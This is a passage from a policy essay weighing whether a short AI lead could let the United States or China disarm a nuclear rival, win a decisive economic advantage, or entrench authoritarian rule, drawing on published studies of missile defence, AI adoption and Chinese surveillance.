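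Rounding to 600 warheads would make the middle figure 55% and leave the others unchanged. Aschenbrenner's example of good missile defence is the interception of "99%" of 300 Iranian missiles fired at Israel. Letting only three conventional missiles through is a great success, but defence against nuclear missiles has to meet a higher standard because three of them could destroy three cities.

The column for 34 warheads reflects Kristensen and Korda's estimate that China has deployed at most about that many with its operational forces. China stores the great majority of its warheads separately from their missiles. A surprise attacker would therefore face far fewer ready-to-fire weapons than the full stockpile, but would still have to destroy the stored warheads before China could use them. China can fix this weakness fairly easily by putting more warheads on missiles. It has already loaded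 more than 100 missiles into new silos and is developing an early-warning system.

The most doubtful assumption in the table is that the attacker stops or misses each warhead independently. A submarine that escapes keeps all its warheads, and a decoy that fools one interceptor will probably fool the next. This correlation makes the attacker more likely to stop every warhead, but it also makes failure far worse. Suppose the 620 warheads come in 62 groups of ten, and the attacker stops each group as a whole with 99% reliability. The chance that none gets through rises from 0.2% to 54%, but the average number that get through is still 6.2, because each failure lets through ten. In the extreme case, the whole attack depends on one thing, such as a program that disables China's command network. The attacker then has a 99% chance of complete success and a 1% chance of facing all 620 warheads.

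The attacker also has to know how reliable its system is. If a president's advisers are 90% sure that it stops 99.99% of warheads, but think there is a 10% chance that an unnoticed countermeasure has cut that rate to 99%, the chance of complete success falls from 94% to 85%. Showing with 95% confidence that a system is 99.99% reliable takes about 30,000 trials without failure. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, point out in an interview with 80,000 Hours that nobody can test a disarming strike against the real targets, because the test might look like the start of a war.

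Some attackers might accept less than complete success. If an attacker could tolerate two nuclear explosions on its territory, its chance of success at 99.9% reliability would rise from 54% to 97%, though at 99% it would still be only about 5%. The policy researcher Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, suggests that authoritarian governments may be more willing to accept such losses. If so, the same technical lead would be more dangerous if China held it than if the United States did.

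### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are the hardest targets. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly rely on sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other. AI might help by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite radar used to search for surface wakes. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) imagines large constellations of radar and laser satellites that find submarines, and underwater drones that follow them.

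Sanchez, in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, reviewed quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI processing of passive sonar improves detection, and only gradually. He sees no meaningful near-term threat to submarine forces that are survivable now. That qualification matters for China because, as Cote (2019) explains, the chance of survival depends on whose submarines they are and who is hunting them. According to CSBA's *Is America’s Dominance Below the Seas Coming to an End?*, American forces trailed Soviet submarines from the early 1960s to the late 1970s, until the Soviet Union learned from a spy ring how noisy its submarines were and made them quieter. Winter-Levy says that even during the years the Soviets needed to close that gap, the United States was never able to carry out a disarming strike.

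Stefanick (2025) notes in *Undersea nuclear forces* that the sensors and underwater drones that threaten missile submarines can also protect them. Russia and China tend to keep their missile submarines close to home, where they are easier to protect. A navy can also create decoys by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, which costs much less than searching an ocean.

AI looks more useful for finding mobile launchers, the lorries that carry many Russian and Chinese missiles, because satellites already collect more images than human analysts can examine. It could still report many false targets, because ordinary lorries far outnumber launchers. Suppose a country has 200 launchers and a million other lorries of similar size, and an AI system recognises every launcher but mistakes one in a thousand of the other lorries for a launcher. It will report 1,200 launchers,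 of which 1,000 are false. An attacker could not spare nuclear warheads for all of them, so it would need several independent kinds of evidence for each target. Rafael Loss and Joseph Johnson, whose argument War on the Rocks summarises, add that few pictures of launchers are available to train such a system.

Simple countermeasures make the search harder still. Crews can drive at night or under cloud, hide in tunnels, cover stretches of road with netting, and send out dummy launchers. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, the Chinese arms-control scholar Li concluded that China's DF-31 launchers might not survive an attack by the huge American arsenal, but that fairly simple measures could stop a proposed American radar system from tracking them continuously. He thought neither side could be fully confident, and an attacker needs confidence far more than a defender does. AI may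 even increase the defender's advantage. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites the analyst Edward Geist's view that AI will make deception more effective and act as a "fog of war machine".

All these defences work best when the target country expects trouble. Pimpale observes that in peacetime the mobile launchers are in their garrisons and most missile submarines are in port, so a surprise attack would have to find only a few submarines at sea. He considers this the most feasible kind of attack, but the attacker would have to prepare for years without anyone noticing.

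### Stopping the missiles that remain

Missile defence could intercept weapons that survive a first strike. If the strike destroyed 99% of an arsenal and the defence intercepted 99% of the rest, together they would stop 99.99%, provided that the two did not fail for the same reason.

By Pimpale's figures, the United States has 44 interceptors designed to stop intercontinental missiles, each with about a 55% chance of hitting its target. If a first strike left China with six warheads, the United States could fire seven interceptors at each and would have about a 98% chance of stopping all six. If the strike destroyed 95% of the arsenal, 31 warheads would remain, and 44 interceptors would have practically no chance of stopping them all. The present defence is therefore likely to stop every surviving warhead only if the first strike destroys nearly the whole arsenal. Decoys would make even six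 warheads harder to stop. If each travelled with nine decoys that radar couldn't tell apart from it, the 44 interceptors would face 60 targets.

The usual proposal for a much larger defence is to put interceptors in orbit. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) calculate in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* that this would take several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors and initially cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. Spending would continue because the satellites would fall out of orbit and need replacing. Stein, Lewis and Lair also say that Russia and China could easily adopt highly effective countermeasures.

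Pimpale accepts that missile defence is too expensive to keep up with attack at today's prices. If an extra missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the attacker can always afford to add more. He argues that AI could reverse this by the mid-2030s, because most of the cost of aerospace equipment is mental work. If the interceptor cost $100,000, it would be cheaper than the missile. This would work only if the lagging country's costs stayed where they are, so it depends directly on the size of the AI lead.

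Pimpale's own evidence doesn't quite support a hundredfold fall in cost, or even a tenfold one. At the two launch companies he examines, research and development make up 28% to 48% of spending, and administration and sales another 21% or 22%. If AI did all that work for free, 31% to 51% of the cost would remain, so total cost would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, AI would also have to remove between two-thirds and four-fifths of the cost of building and launching the products. Some of that saving is possible, since Pimpale points out that some components are expensive mainly because of research and testing, such as a $100,000 navigation sensor whose parts cost only a few thousand dollars. But at a 55% hit rate, stopping a warhead with 99.99% reliability takes 12 interceptors, which at $100,000 each cost more than the missile. Many more interceptors would be on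 the wrong side of the Earth at the time.

Pimpale estimates that a country would need two to five years to break out after its AI lead became large enough. The follower would notice new satellites long before then, and with today's lag it would have equally good AI within a year. His argument therefore depends on a lead that grows and lasts, or on preparations that stay secret.

The sceptics are least sure about a very fast acceleration. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear deterrence survived earlier inventions partly because they came slowly enough for rivals to protect their forces, and that AI may advance too fast for that. Lalwani agrees that a fast takeoff could change the conclusion. Countries could deploy low-tech countermeasures such as netting and decoys within months, but only if they knew what they were hiding from.

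### What cyber tests and the war in Ukraine show

The best recent evidence that frontier models have a military use comes from the UK AI Security Institute's tests on a simulated corporate network. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than earlier models, and China's Kimi K3 did not match them. A state can use a lead in cyberattack as soon as it has the model, without having to manufacture anything. But the lead is short-lived, because a secret software flaw is useless to attackers once someone repairs it, and Chinese models have usually caught up in cyber skill within months.

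A corporate network is also much easier to attack than the networks that control nuclear weapons. According to 80,000 Hours' interview, the American nuclear command system consists of more than 150 separate systems, and nuclear states use different software and radio frequencies, and in some places no digital technology. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. Winter-Levy still considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken deterrence, and the hardest to assess. He suggests that an attacker would most likely use one to delay retaliation while other weapons find their targets. Even a completely successful cyberattack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander what to do if Britain has been destroyed, and during the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to trigger a launch if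 its leaders were dead.

The war in Ukraine shows how quickly an advantage in drones disappears. When each army learned to jam the other's radio links, both turned to drones that are controlled through a long optical fibre, which nobody can jam, or that steer themselves over the last stretch. The self-steering software runs on a small chip and has little to do with frontier models. Through 2025 drones made it very dangerous for either army to move in the open, which mostly helped the defender. They also let the weaker country strike far behind the front. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and attacked airfields that housed strategic bombers. Winter-Levy cites this attack as a model for getting round even a perfect missile defence, by smuggling a nuclear device into the enemy's country in advance.

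China's armed forces are also trying to buy AI, and some of their public tenders are for systems built on open models such as DeepSeek's. A tender is weak evidence that the supplier delivered the system or that any unit has trained with it. But if open models are good enough for routine military work, such as sorting intelligence reports or planning supplies, a lead of a few months at the frontier will make little difference to that work.

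### From a capable model to a fielded weapon

The present AI lead is much shorter than the time it takes to build large weapons. Kristensen and Korda report that Sentinel, the next American land-based missile, is at least four years late and about 81% over budget, so the missile it replaces will stay in service until at least 2050 instead of the mid-2030s. The first of the new Columbia-class submarines is about 17 months late, roughly twice the American lead in AI models. Russia's Sarmat missile is more than eight years behind schedule, and most of its test launches have failed.

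AI could shorten the design work and some of the paperwork, but rockets would still need test flights before anyone could rely on them. Pimpale himself expects that the speed of running experiments would eventually limit development, however capable the AI became. Aschenbrenner, however, argues that superintelligence would solve robotics and that robots would then build many more factories. This may well happen, but the first robot factories would need machinery, materials and workers from the existing economy.

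Slow building does not by itself cancel a lead, because both sides have to build. What counts is the difference:

lead in fielded weapons = lead in AI + follower's building time − leader's building time.

Suppose the United States is nine months ahead in AI and needs 60 months to field a weapon. If China needs 48 months, it will have the weapon three months before the United States. If China needs 72, the American lead will grow to 21 months. These building times are invented, but they show that a year's difference in procurement matters more than the present difference between models. A short AI lead is most likely to matter in software, because building time is close to zero for both sides.

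### Attack or defence

Whether AI favours attack or defence depends on the kind of warfare. In cyber conflict the answer is still unknown, and may depend on who gets a new model first. A country a few months ahead can use its best model to find and repair flaws in its own systems before a rival can exploit them, so a short lead is useful even to a government that never attacks anyone. In nuclear strategy the retaliating side has a large advantage, because it succeeds if a few of its warheads survive. Winter-Levy and Lalwani conclude that, as long as this remains true, AI could make one country much stronger without letting it dominate another nuclear power.

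That would still allow a good deal of coercion. Winter-Levy notes that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's. Washington can pressure Moscow in many ways, but not over matters for which Russia would risk nuclear war. A large AI lead over China would probably have similar limits.

Fear of a disarming strike could do damage well before anyone can carry one out. Pimpale expects that governments that merely believe their deterrent is in danger will build more warheads, plan to launch on warning of an attack instead of waiting for an explosion, and perhaps sabotage the leader's AI projects. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* similarly concludes that the less confidence a nuclear state has in its second strike, the more likely it is to automate its armed forces in ways that let a crisis escalate at machine speed. An American lead large enough to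 frighten China but too small to disarm it could therefore make the United States less safe.

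## Judging whether a lead becomes economic power

Even if a lead in AI didn't let a country disarm a nuclear rival, it might make that country so rich that the rival couldn't keep up. Aschenbrenner (2024) expects superintelligence to bring a decisive economic advantage as well as a military one. Whether a lead of months could bring such an economic advantage depends partly on who gains from a new technology. On one theory, most of the gains go to the country that invents it, while on the other they go to the country that uses it in the most factories, farms and offices.

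### Inventors and adopters

Political scientists call the first view leading-sector theory. In this theory, a country gets ahead in a few new industries, earns monopoly profits before others can enter, and uses the profits to build power. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues for the second view in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). According to Wellisz's review for the International Monetary Fund, *Tomorrow's Electricity* (2024), the book's central claim is that long-run growth depends much more on spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, across many sectors than on dominating a few industries.

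One of Ding's main cases is the Second Industrial Revolution, from about 1870 to 1914. Germany led the most scientific of the new industries, and by 1914 its firms made nearly 90% of the world's synthetic dyes. Yet the United States replaced Britain as the most productive economy, although leading-sector theory suggests that Germany should have. Ding credits machine tools, which cut metal parts so accurately that workers could assemble them without filing each one to fit. American manufacturers used these methods first for guns, then for sewing machines, bicycles and cars. By 1907 American industry used more than twice as much machinery per worker as German or British industry.

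Ding attributes this spread more to ordinary engineers than to great inventors. American science was still behind Europe's at the time, but American colleges and technical institutes trained many mechanical engineers, and engineering societies agreed on standard sizes for screws and other parts. This made it easier for one factory to use a method that had worked in another.

The economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates of income per head support Ding less clearly. In 1870 American income was 23% below Britain's and German income 42% below. By 1913 American income was 8% above Britain's, and German income was still 26% below. Income per head therefore grew faster than Britain's by about 0.8 percentage points a year in the United States and 0.6 in Germany, a small difference between the leading adopter of new technology and the leading inventor. Germany started poorer and had more to copy,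 which may have helped it. The United States also had abundant land and minerals, a huge home market, and a population that more than doubled.

Ding's other cases are Britain in the first Industrial Revolution and Japan in the late twentieth century. Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected its economy to overtake theirs. But American businesses made wider use of computers, and Japan never overtook the United States. Three cases are a small sample, and historians chose the important technology in each one in hindsight. Still, Japan's example is a good reason not to infer national power from success in one industry.

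In testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee, Ding (2023) said that his argument is about economic growth and applies less to other ways AI could affect national security. Someone can therefore accept his whole argument and still worry about a short lead in cyberattack capabilities.

Many people who agree with Ding about adoption think it favours China. *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion* (Culbreth, 2026) quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution as saying that China is running "a different kind of race", for adoption instead of breakthroughs. Ding himself thought the United States was better placed, because its AI specialists are spread more widely through the economy. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he points to China's weak adoption of earlier information technologies, its regulatory obstacles and its shortage of skilled people.

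### AI that does the adopting

In an interview reprinted in *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding expects a "diffusion marathon" in which economies absorb AI over decades. Amodei replies that slow adoption is real but will only delay AI's effects. He says that businesses are adopting AI much faster than any previous technology, and that start-ups will act as "glue" between AI and old-fashioned companies, or replace those companies if that fails. His company sells AI to businesses, so he sees their demand firsthand and also profits if people believe it is unstoppable.

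The stronger part of the reply concerns the engineers in Ding's history. A factory owner in 1890 needed someone who understood both the new machines and the old factory, and training such people took years. An AI agent might read a company's records, learn how its software works and write the code for any missing connections itself. Once one agent could do the job, developers could run thousands of copies. That would shorten many of the delays that slowed the adoption of electricity.

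This would weaken both Ding's case for slow adoption and his case for an American advantage. If AI can do an engineer's work, the shortage of engineers matters less to a Chinese company with a nine-month-old model. The scarce resource becomes the chips to run the agents, and the American advantage in chips is large. Other delays would remain in both countries, because an agent can't settle who is liable for a wrong diagnosis, put sensors on an old lathe, or persuade a manager to give up half his department.

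### Growth forecasts and their bottlenecks

Amodei suggests that sustained growth of 10–20% a year may be possible. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects growth of tens of per cent a year. Rich countries usually grow by 2% or 3%. At 15% an economy doubles in five years, and at 30% in less than three.

Economists who start from individual tasks tend to get far smaller numbers. Daron Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), estimated that AI could affect about 20% of tasks in the American economy and that automating 23% of those would pay within ten years. This makes 4.6% of all tasks. He put the average cost saving at 14.4%, and

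0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066,

or 0.66% more productivity after a decade. His inputs describe early chatbots and, for the 23%, computer vision, so they are much too low for AI agents that can work for hours. Suppose instead that AI affects 80% of tasks, that using it pays in every one, and that it halves their cost. Total costs then fall by 40%, and the same resources produce 67% more. Spread over ten years, that adds about 5% a year. The sum leaves out new products and faster science, on which the high forecasts rely heavily.

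Even drastic automation may produce only moderate growth because of bottlenecks. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) that essential work which is hard to improve can hold back the whole economy, however productive the rest becomes. Amodei uses farming to illustrate how people can shift to the remaining work. When machines do 90% of a job, people can do ten times as much of the other 10%. In general, if AI does a share s of all work for free and people move to the rest, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). Each growth rate therefore requires AI to take over a certain share of work within ten years.

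| Annual growth for ten years | Output multiplies by | Share of all work AI must take over |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.3 | 26% |
| 10% | 2.6 | 61% |
| 15% | 4.0 | 75% |
| 20% | 6.2 | 84% |
| 30% | 13.8 | 93% |

The table attributes all growth to AI and assumes that labour is the only thing in short supply and that people want every good in fixed proportions. If people spend more on whatever AI makes cheap, less automation will be needed. If energy, land or machinery runs short, even 93% automation may not be enough. "All work" includes nursing, building and cleaning, so growth of 15% or more is hard to reach without capable robots. Amodei answers that developers usually fix a model's weaknesses within months and that AI will speed up robotics too. The first point is true of software, but a robot also has to be built, and the owner of a kitchen or a building site has to buy it.

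China is one large precedent for growth at the bottom of Amodei's range. Its economy grew by about 10% a year for three decades after 1978, mostly by adopting technology that other countries had invented. The United States can't simply repeat this, because China started from great poverty, but China's growth suggests that a country can get rich from technology it didn't invent.

### A follower that gets the technology late

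Suppose that two economies are the same size, and AI raises growth in one to 15% a year while the other stays at 3%. After ten years the first has multiplied by 4.05 and the second by 1.34, so the first is three times as large. Now let the second economy reach 15% after two years. The gap stops growing at that point, and the leader is ahead by

(1.15/1.03)² ≈ 1.25,

or about 25%, for as long as both keep growing at the same rate.

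| The follower reaches 15% growth after | Leader's economy compared with the follower's, after ten years |
|---|---|
| 9 months | 9% larger |
| 2 years | 25% larger |
| 5 years | 74% larger |
| Never | 3 times as large |

A lead of nine months, the upper end of the present estimate, would give the leader a 9% economic advantage if the follower then adopts AI equally well. A 25% advantage would be valuable, but the American economy is already about 50% larger than China's at market exchange rates, and the United States can't dictate to China. Adjusted for prices in each country, China's economy is larger. The economic version of the claim holds only if the follower gets the technology very late or never.

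China has so far reached each level of model capability late, but running AI throughout an economy takes far more chips than training one good model. A chip shortage might therefore hold back its growth for years after its models had caught up. If the follower's growth rose only to 8%, the leader's economy would be 87% larger after ten years. This makes having more chips for everyday use a more plausible source of a lasting economic lead than having the best model.

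A follower could also overtake the leader by using AI more widely. If it started two years late but then grew at 18% a year while the leader grew at 15%, it would move ahead after another eight and a half years.

### Use at home

The best direct comparison of AI use favours the United States per person and China in total. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a Microsoft estimate from November 2025 that 26.3% of working-age Americans and 15.4% of working-age Chinese used AI, which CSIS converts into about 58 million American users and 150 million Chinese. The share of users matters more for productivity, and on that measure Ding's view of the two countries looked right in 2025. The total affects the size of the market and the data that companies can collect. Neither number measures how much people use AI or what they use it for.

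China has a national programme to catch up. In August 2025 its cabinet issued the "AI+" plan, which covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation (State Council, 2025). Its targets are a "penetration rate" for smart devices and AI agents above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. A related plan, translated by CSET as *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, calls for 1,000 model enterprises. In October 2026 the industry ministry added a plan for software. According to ChinaTechNews' *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026), the goal is to put AI development platforms into more than 20,000 large software companies by 2028.

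Chinese officials already report impressive results, but their figures differ. On 1 December, Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) cited the planning commission as saying that AI's penetration of key industries had passed 80%. Two days later, Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) cited an industry ministry official as saying that just over 30% of manufacturers above a minimum size had adopted AI. Both outlets are state-owned. The figures may cover different industries, and Xinhua doesn't explain how the commission measures penetration. Officials who have to reach 70% by 2027 also have a strong incentive to count minimal uses, such as a single AI camera in a factory. The 30% figure is more believable, partly because Global Times also reports that high costs and the variety of uses still hold back adoption.

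Usage figures are harder to inflate in this way. In the article that Gardels quotes, the state security minister said that China had over 500 million AI users in June 2026 and that they used over 140 trillion tokens (the pieces of words that models process) a day. That is about 280,000 tokens a day for each user, much more than most people could read, so most of the use must come from software and agents running in the background. Serious adoption by businesses would produce this pattern, but the total could also include a lot of waste.

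American figures vary just as widely. In the Census Bureau's survey, which includes very small firms, the share using AI to produce goods or services rose from under 4% in September 2023 to about 9% in mid-2025. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025* found that 88% of respondents worked for organisations that regularly used AI in at least one function, but it covered much larger organisations and used a much looser definition of adoption. Only 39% of its respondents reported any effect on operating profit, and most of those put it below 5%. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it had little reason to understate the effect.

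The effect on output was also small in that period. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming reported in *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025) that American users of generative AI saved 5.4% of their working hours, which is 1.4% of the hours of all workers. They calculated that this raised productivity by about 1.1%. Workers gave these answers in late 2024, before agents could do hours of work alone, and a worker who finishes early doesn't necessarily produce more. Amodei notes that datacentres already account for a substantial part of American growth. That growth comes from building AI, and it will continue only if customers eventually earn enough from using AI to pay for the datacentres.

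### Models abroad

American and Chinese companies also compete for customers in other countries. American companies mostly sell access to closed models, while Chinese companies have released many of their best models openly, so a bank in Brazil can run one without paying the developer. Chinese models are also cheap to rent. In the British cyberattack test, they cost about a seventieth as much per attempt as American models.

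Chinese models do well where customers choose freely among open models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) reports that Chinese models made up 17.1% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main library of open models, in the year to August 2025, compared with 15.8% for American ones. But a downloaded model may never be used, and closed models can't be downloaded. Traffic on OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many rival models, is a better measure. The company's *State of AI* (2025) reports that Chinese open models handled about 13% of this traffic on average over a year, and nearly 30% in some weeks. OpenRouter's customers are mostly programmers who compare prices, so the share among large companies is probably lower. Anthropic, which competes for large companies' business, says that they use Chinese open models less than closed frontier ones, and that investors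 doubt whether the Chinese developers can make money.

Anthropic nevertheless concedes that low prices could make up for weaker models. In the worse of its two scenarios for 2028, Huawei and Alibaba datacentres spread through poorer countries, running older chips and second-rate but adequate models, and give Beijing considerable influence over those markets. In this scenario, China can spare those chips only because it uses American ones at home. If Anthropic is right, China's shortage of chips limits its sales abroad as well as its growth at home.

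Open models are a poor instrument of economic power. A developer earns little from a model that others run for themselves, and no government can switch off a copy that a foreign bank has already downloaded. Open models do more to reduce American influence than to create Chinese influence, because a country that can fall back on a free model has less to fear from losing an American one. Datacentres and cloud contracts create more dependence, because customers continue to need repairs, spare parts and upgrades.

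A country also stands to gain less from selling AI abroad than from using it well at home. Amodei imagines AI companies, chipmakers and related businesses earning about $3 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of American output. Even if all of it came from foreign customers and counted as American income, it would add about as much as one year of growth at 10%. A country that won every export market but adopted AI a year later at home would therefore gain little overall.

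## What AI changes for rulers in authoritarian states

A government that is behind in AI can still use it on its own citizens. Ruling by force takes many people to eavesdrop, inform, censor, make arrests and, as a last resort, shoot. When they refuse, a regime can fall quickly. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig and the security forces let them pass. A month later the Berlin Wall opened. In August 1991 Soviet commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament building for the leaders of a coup, and the coup collapsed after three days. In *The Weakness of the Strongmen*, the historian Kotkin (2026) recalls later mass revolts against rigged elections in Ukraine, Georgia and Kyrgyzstan.

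An officer's refusal to obey doesn't always stop a crackdown. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian would not lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. Other units killed protesters anyway, and a military court imprisoned him. But a ruler can't know beforehand how many officers will refuse.

Watching people also takes a lot of labour. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 staff and 189,000 informers for a population of 16.4 million. China would need about 24 million staff and informers to match that proportion. Amodei and Aschenbrenner fear that AI will free rulers from this dependence on people. Some of the tools they have in mind are already in use, and others don't exist.

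### Tools in use and tools imagined

Surveillance is the most advanced use of AI by authoritarian rulers. Chinese police already use facial recognition on a large scale, and language models can now read what people write and say. A billion adults each speaking roughly 16,000 words a day would produce about 21 trillion tokens, equal to 15% of the state security minister's figure for China's total daily AI use in June 2026. China therefore already has the computing capacity to have AI read a transcript of everything its citizens say. Recording it all would be harder. Amodei expects powerful AI to solve that too, by breaking into almost any computer system, and thinks it might then list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. Its ability to make such a list is pure conjecture, and the list would be hard to check. Reading the transcripts doesn't require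 a frontier model, so an American lead of several months would do little to prevent it.

The best-documented case of AI-assisted repression is in Xinjiang, a region of western China where the government has detained perhaps a million Uyghurs and other Muslims. Police there use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police app for *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) and found that it directed officers to investigate people who used too much electricity, avoided the front door or kept away from their neighbours. According to a secret bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the same year, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them,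 nearly two-thirds, to "education and training", the official name for the camps.

Yet the campaign used more people than before. Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted about 100,000 advertisements for security jobs in Xinjiang in a single year, and the Party sent more than a million officials to stay in Muslim households. Much of the platform seems to have run on simple rules rather than machine learning. The platform helped officials choose whom to detain, but people still collected much of the data and made the arrests.

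Language models make censorship easier, because they can recognise a complaint that avoids every forbidden word. In March 2025 TechCrunch described a leaked set of 133,000 examples, apparently for training a model to flag sensitive posts. Some were complaints about rural poverty or police who extort money from businesses. Chinese developers also have to censor their own models. A technical standard from 2024 requires a model to refuse at least 95% of the test questions that the developer has marked for refusal. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 political questions to Chinese and foreign models in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026). DeepSeek's and Baidu's models refused about a third of them, while OpenAI's and Meta's refused less than 3%.

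Amodei imagines propaganda delivered by a personal AI agent that gets to know someone over years and gradually shapes all their opinions. The evidence so far comes from much shorter contact. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with chatbots. The chatbots changed people's views, mainly by supplying many factual claims, and the most persuasive chatbots tended to be less accurate. But changing someone's mind about a policy they rarely think about is easier than making them loyal to a government whose police they deal with every week.

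Autonomous force is much less developed. Armies have self-steering drones, but no government has machines that can search a flat, hold a street and take prisoners away without human officers. The millions of robotic police that Aschenbrenner describes in Situational Awareness are therefore a forecast. However, a ruler may not need them, because the disobedience that ended past regimes was mostly refusal to shoot, and killing is easier to automate than policing. A few hundred loyal drone operators might break up a crowd that a division of conscripts would refuse to fire on.

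Aschenbrenner also expects near-perfect lie detection. In a 2024 study, Alicia von Schenk and colleagues trained a language model to spot false written statements, and it was right about 67% of the time. Even a far better detector would make many mistakes. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the Chinese Communist Party's roughly 100 million members is disloyal, and a test correctly identifies 99% of disloyal members and 99% of loyal ones. It will catch 99,000 disloyal members and wrongly accuse 999,000 loyal ones. Xinjiang suggests that a government may accept this many errors when it distrusts a whole population, but making them among the people it relies on would be more dangerous.

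### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The main evidence that AI helps an authoritarian government keep control comes from *AI-tocracy*, a study by four economists (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). They studied whether facial recognition reduces unrest in China and whether police purchases of it help Chinese AI companies. They matched 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database of world news reports, with nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. In 28,023 of those contracts, public security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies. One police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

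Police bought more AI and more surveillance cameras after unrest. When a prefecture (a large administrative district) had about 18 more unrest events in a quarter, an increase of one standard deviation, its police bought about 0.7 more AI contracts in the next quarter (0.2 standard deviations), compared with an average of 1.7. AI purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, so the police seem to have been responding to it.

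Unrest and police purchases might still have a common cause, such as a local economic boom. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather to isolate unrest unrelated to police budgets. They combined 18 weather measures, such as rain and thunder, with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day, and used an algorithm to choose the combinations that best predicted local unrest. The estimated effect on purchases rose from 0.20 to 0.38, but this figure depends partly on how the method randomly divides the data. Over 100 random divisions, the median estimate was 0.24, much closer to the simple comparison's 0.20.

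It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because police buy AI where they expect trouble. A simple comparison could make AI look as if it caused unrest. Beraja and colleagues instead tested whether weather that favours unrest has less effect in places that already have more AI. Leaving out the controls, their equation is

unrest = a × AI + b × weather + c × (AI × weather),

where "AI" is what the local police had bought by the previous quarter. The estimate of b is 0.92 and that of c is −0.23, so one standard deviation more AI reduces the effect of the weather by about a quarter. The 95% confidence interval for c runs from about −0.45 to zero, which means the true reduction could be nearly half or almost nothing. With both AI and cameras, the estimated reduction is more than half. Cameras alone had no such effect.

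Two further tests support the result. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies had no clear effect on unrest, which makes it less likely that the result arises only because well-run local governments buy more technology and also have fewer protests. Past unrest also did not change the effect of the weather. But prefectures did not get facial recognition at random, so some other difference between them could still explain part of the result.

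Police departments also hired fewer officers in the year after buying AI, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. This is the most direct evidence that AI can replace some of the people a ruler depends on, but it concerns people who carry out patrols and surveillance, and the study provides no evidence about whether anyone would obey an order to shoot.

The companies gained as well. Within two years of its first police contract after a period of high unrest, a company had released about ten more software products, an increase of nearly half, and some of these were for commercial customers. It was also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues conclude that repression and innovation can reinforce each other. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) instead describes a trade-off in which surveillance gives researchers more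 data while censorship and control discourage creativity. The data advantage is clear in facial recognition, where the police own the pictures, but much less obvious for language models, which learn from text that censors have made poorer.

Beraja and colleagues do not think China's stability has depended mainly on AI so far. Their data end before language models became widely used. They measured local unrest, most of which never threatened the Party. If people stopped protesting because they feared the cameras, their grievances remained, and Beijing had fewer ways to learn about them.

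### Whether a dictatorship could become permanent

In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that lock-in is technically possible, though not that it is likely. Human institutions change because people die and their successors want different things. A digital system could store its goals exactly and correct copying errors by comparing many copies. If such systems could also do the work of officials, engineers and soldiers, an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years, provided that no rival was strong enough to disrupt it.

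The economist Bryan Caplan had a similar worry in 2008, when he gave a 5% chance on Econlib that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. He had noted on Econlib in 2005 that the worst regimes were short-lived. Military defeat ended Hitler's in under 13 years, and Deng Xiaoping relaxed Mao's system soon after Mao died. Caplan asked whether such regimes are bound to be brief or whether the world was lucky.

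80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* lists war, resistance and failed succession as the usual causes of totalitarian regimes' collapse. AI would have to deal with all three to prevent collapse, and obedient machines are most obviously useful against resistance. However, of the 303 dictators the political scientist Milan Svolik counted as losing power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, insiders removed 205 in coups and popular uprisings removed only 32. Suppose a regime has a 2% chance of ending each year, with causes in Svolik's proportions.

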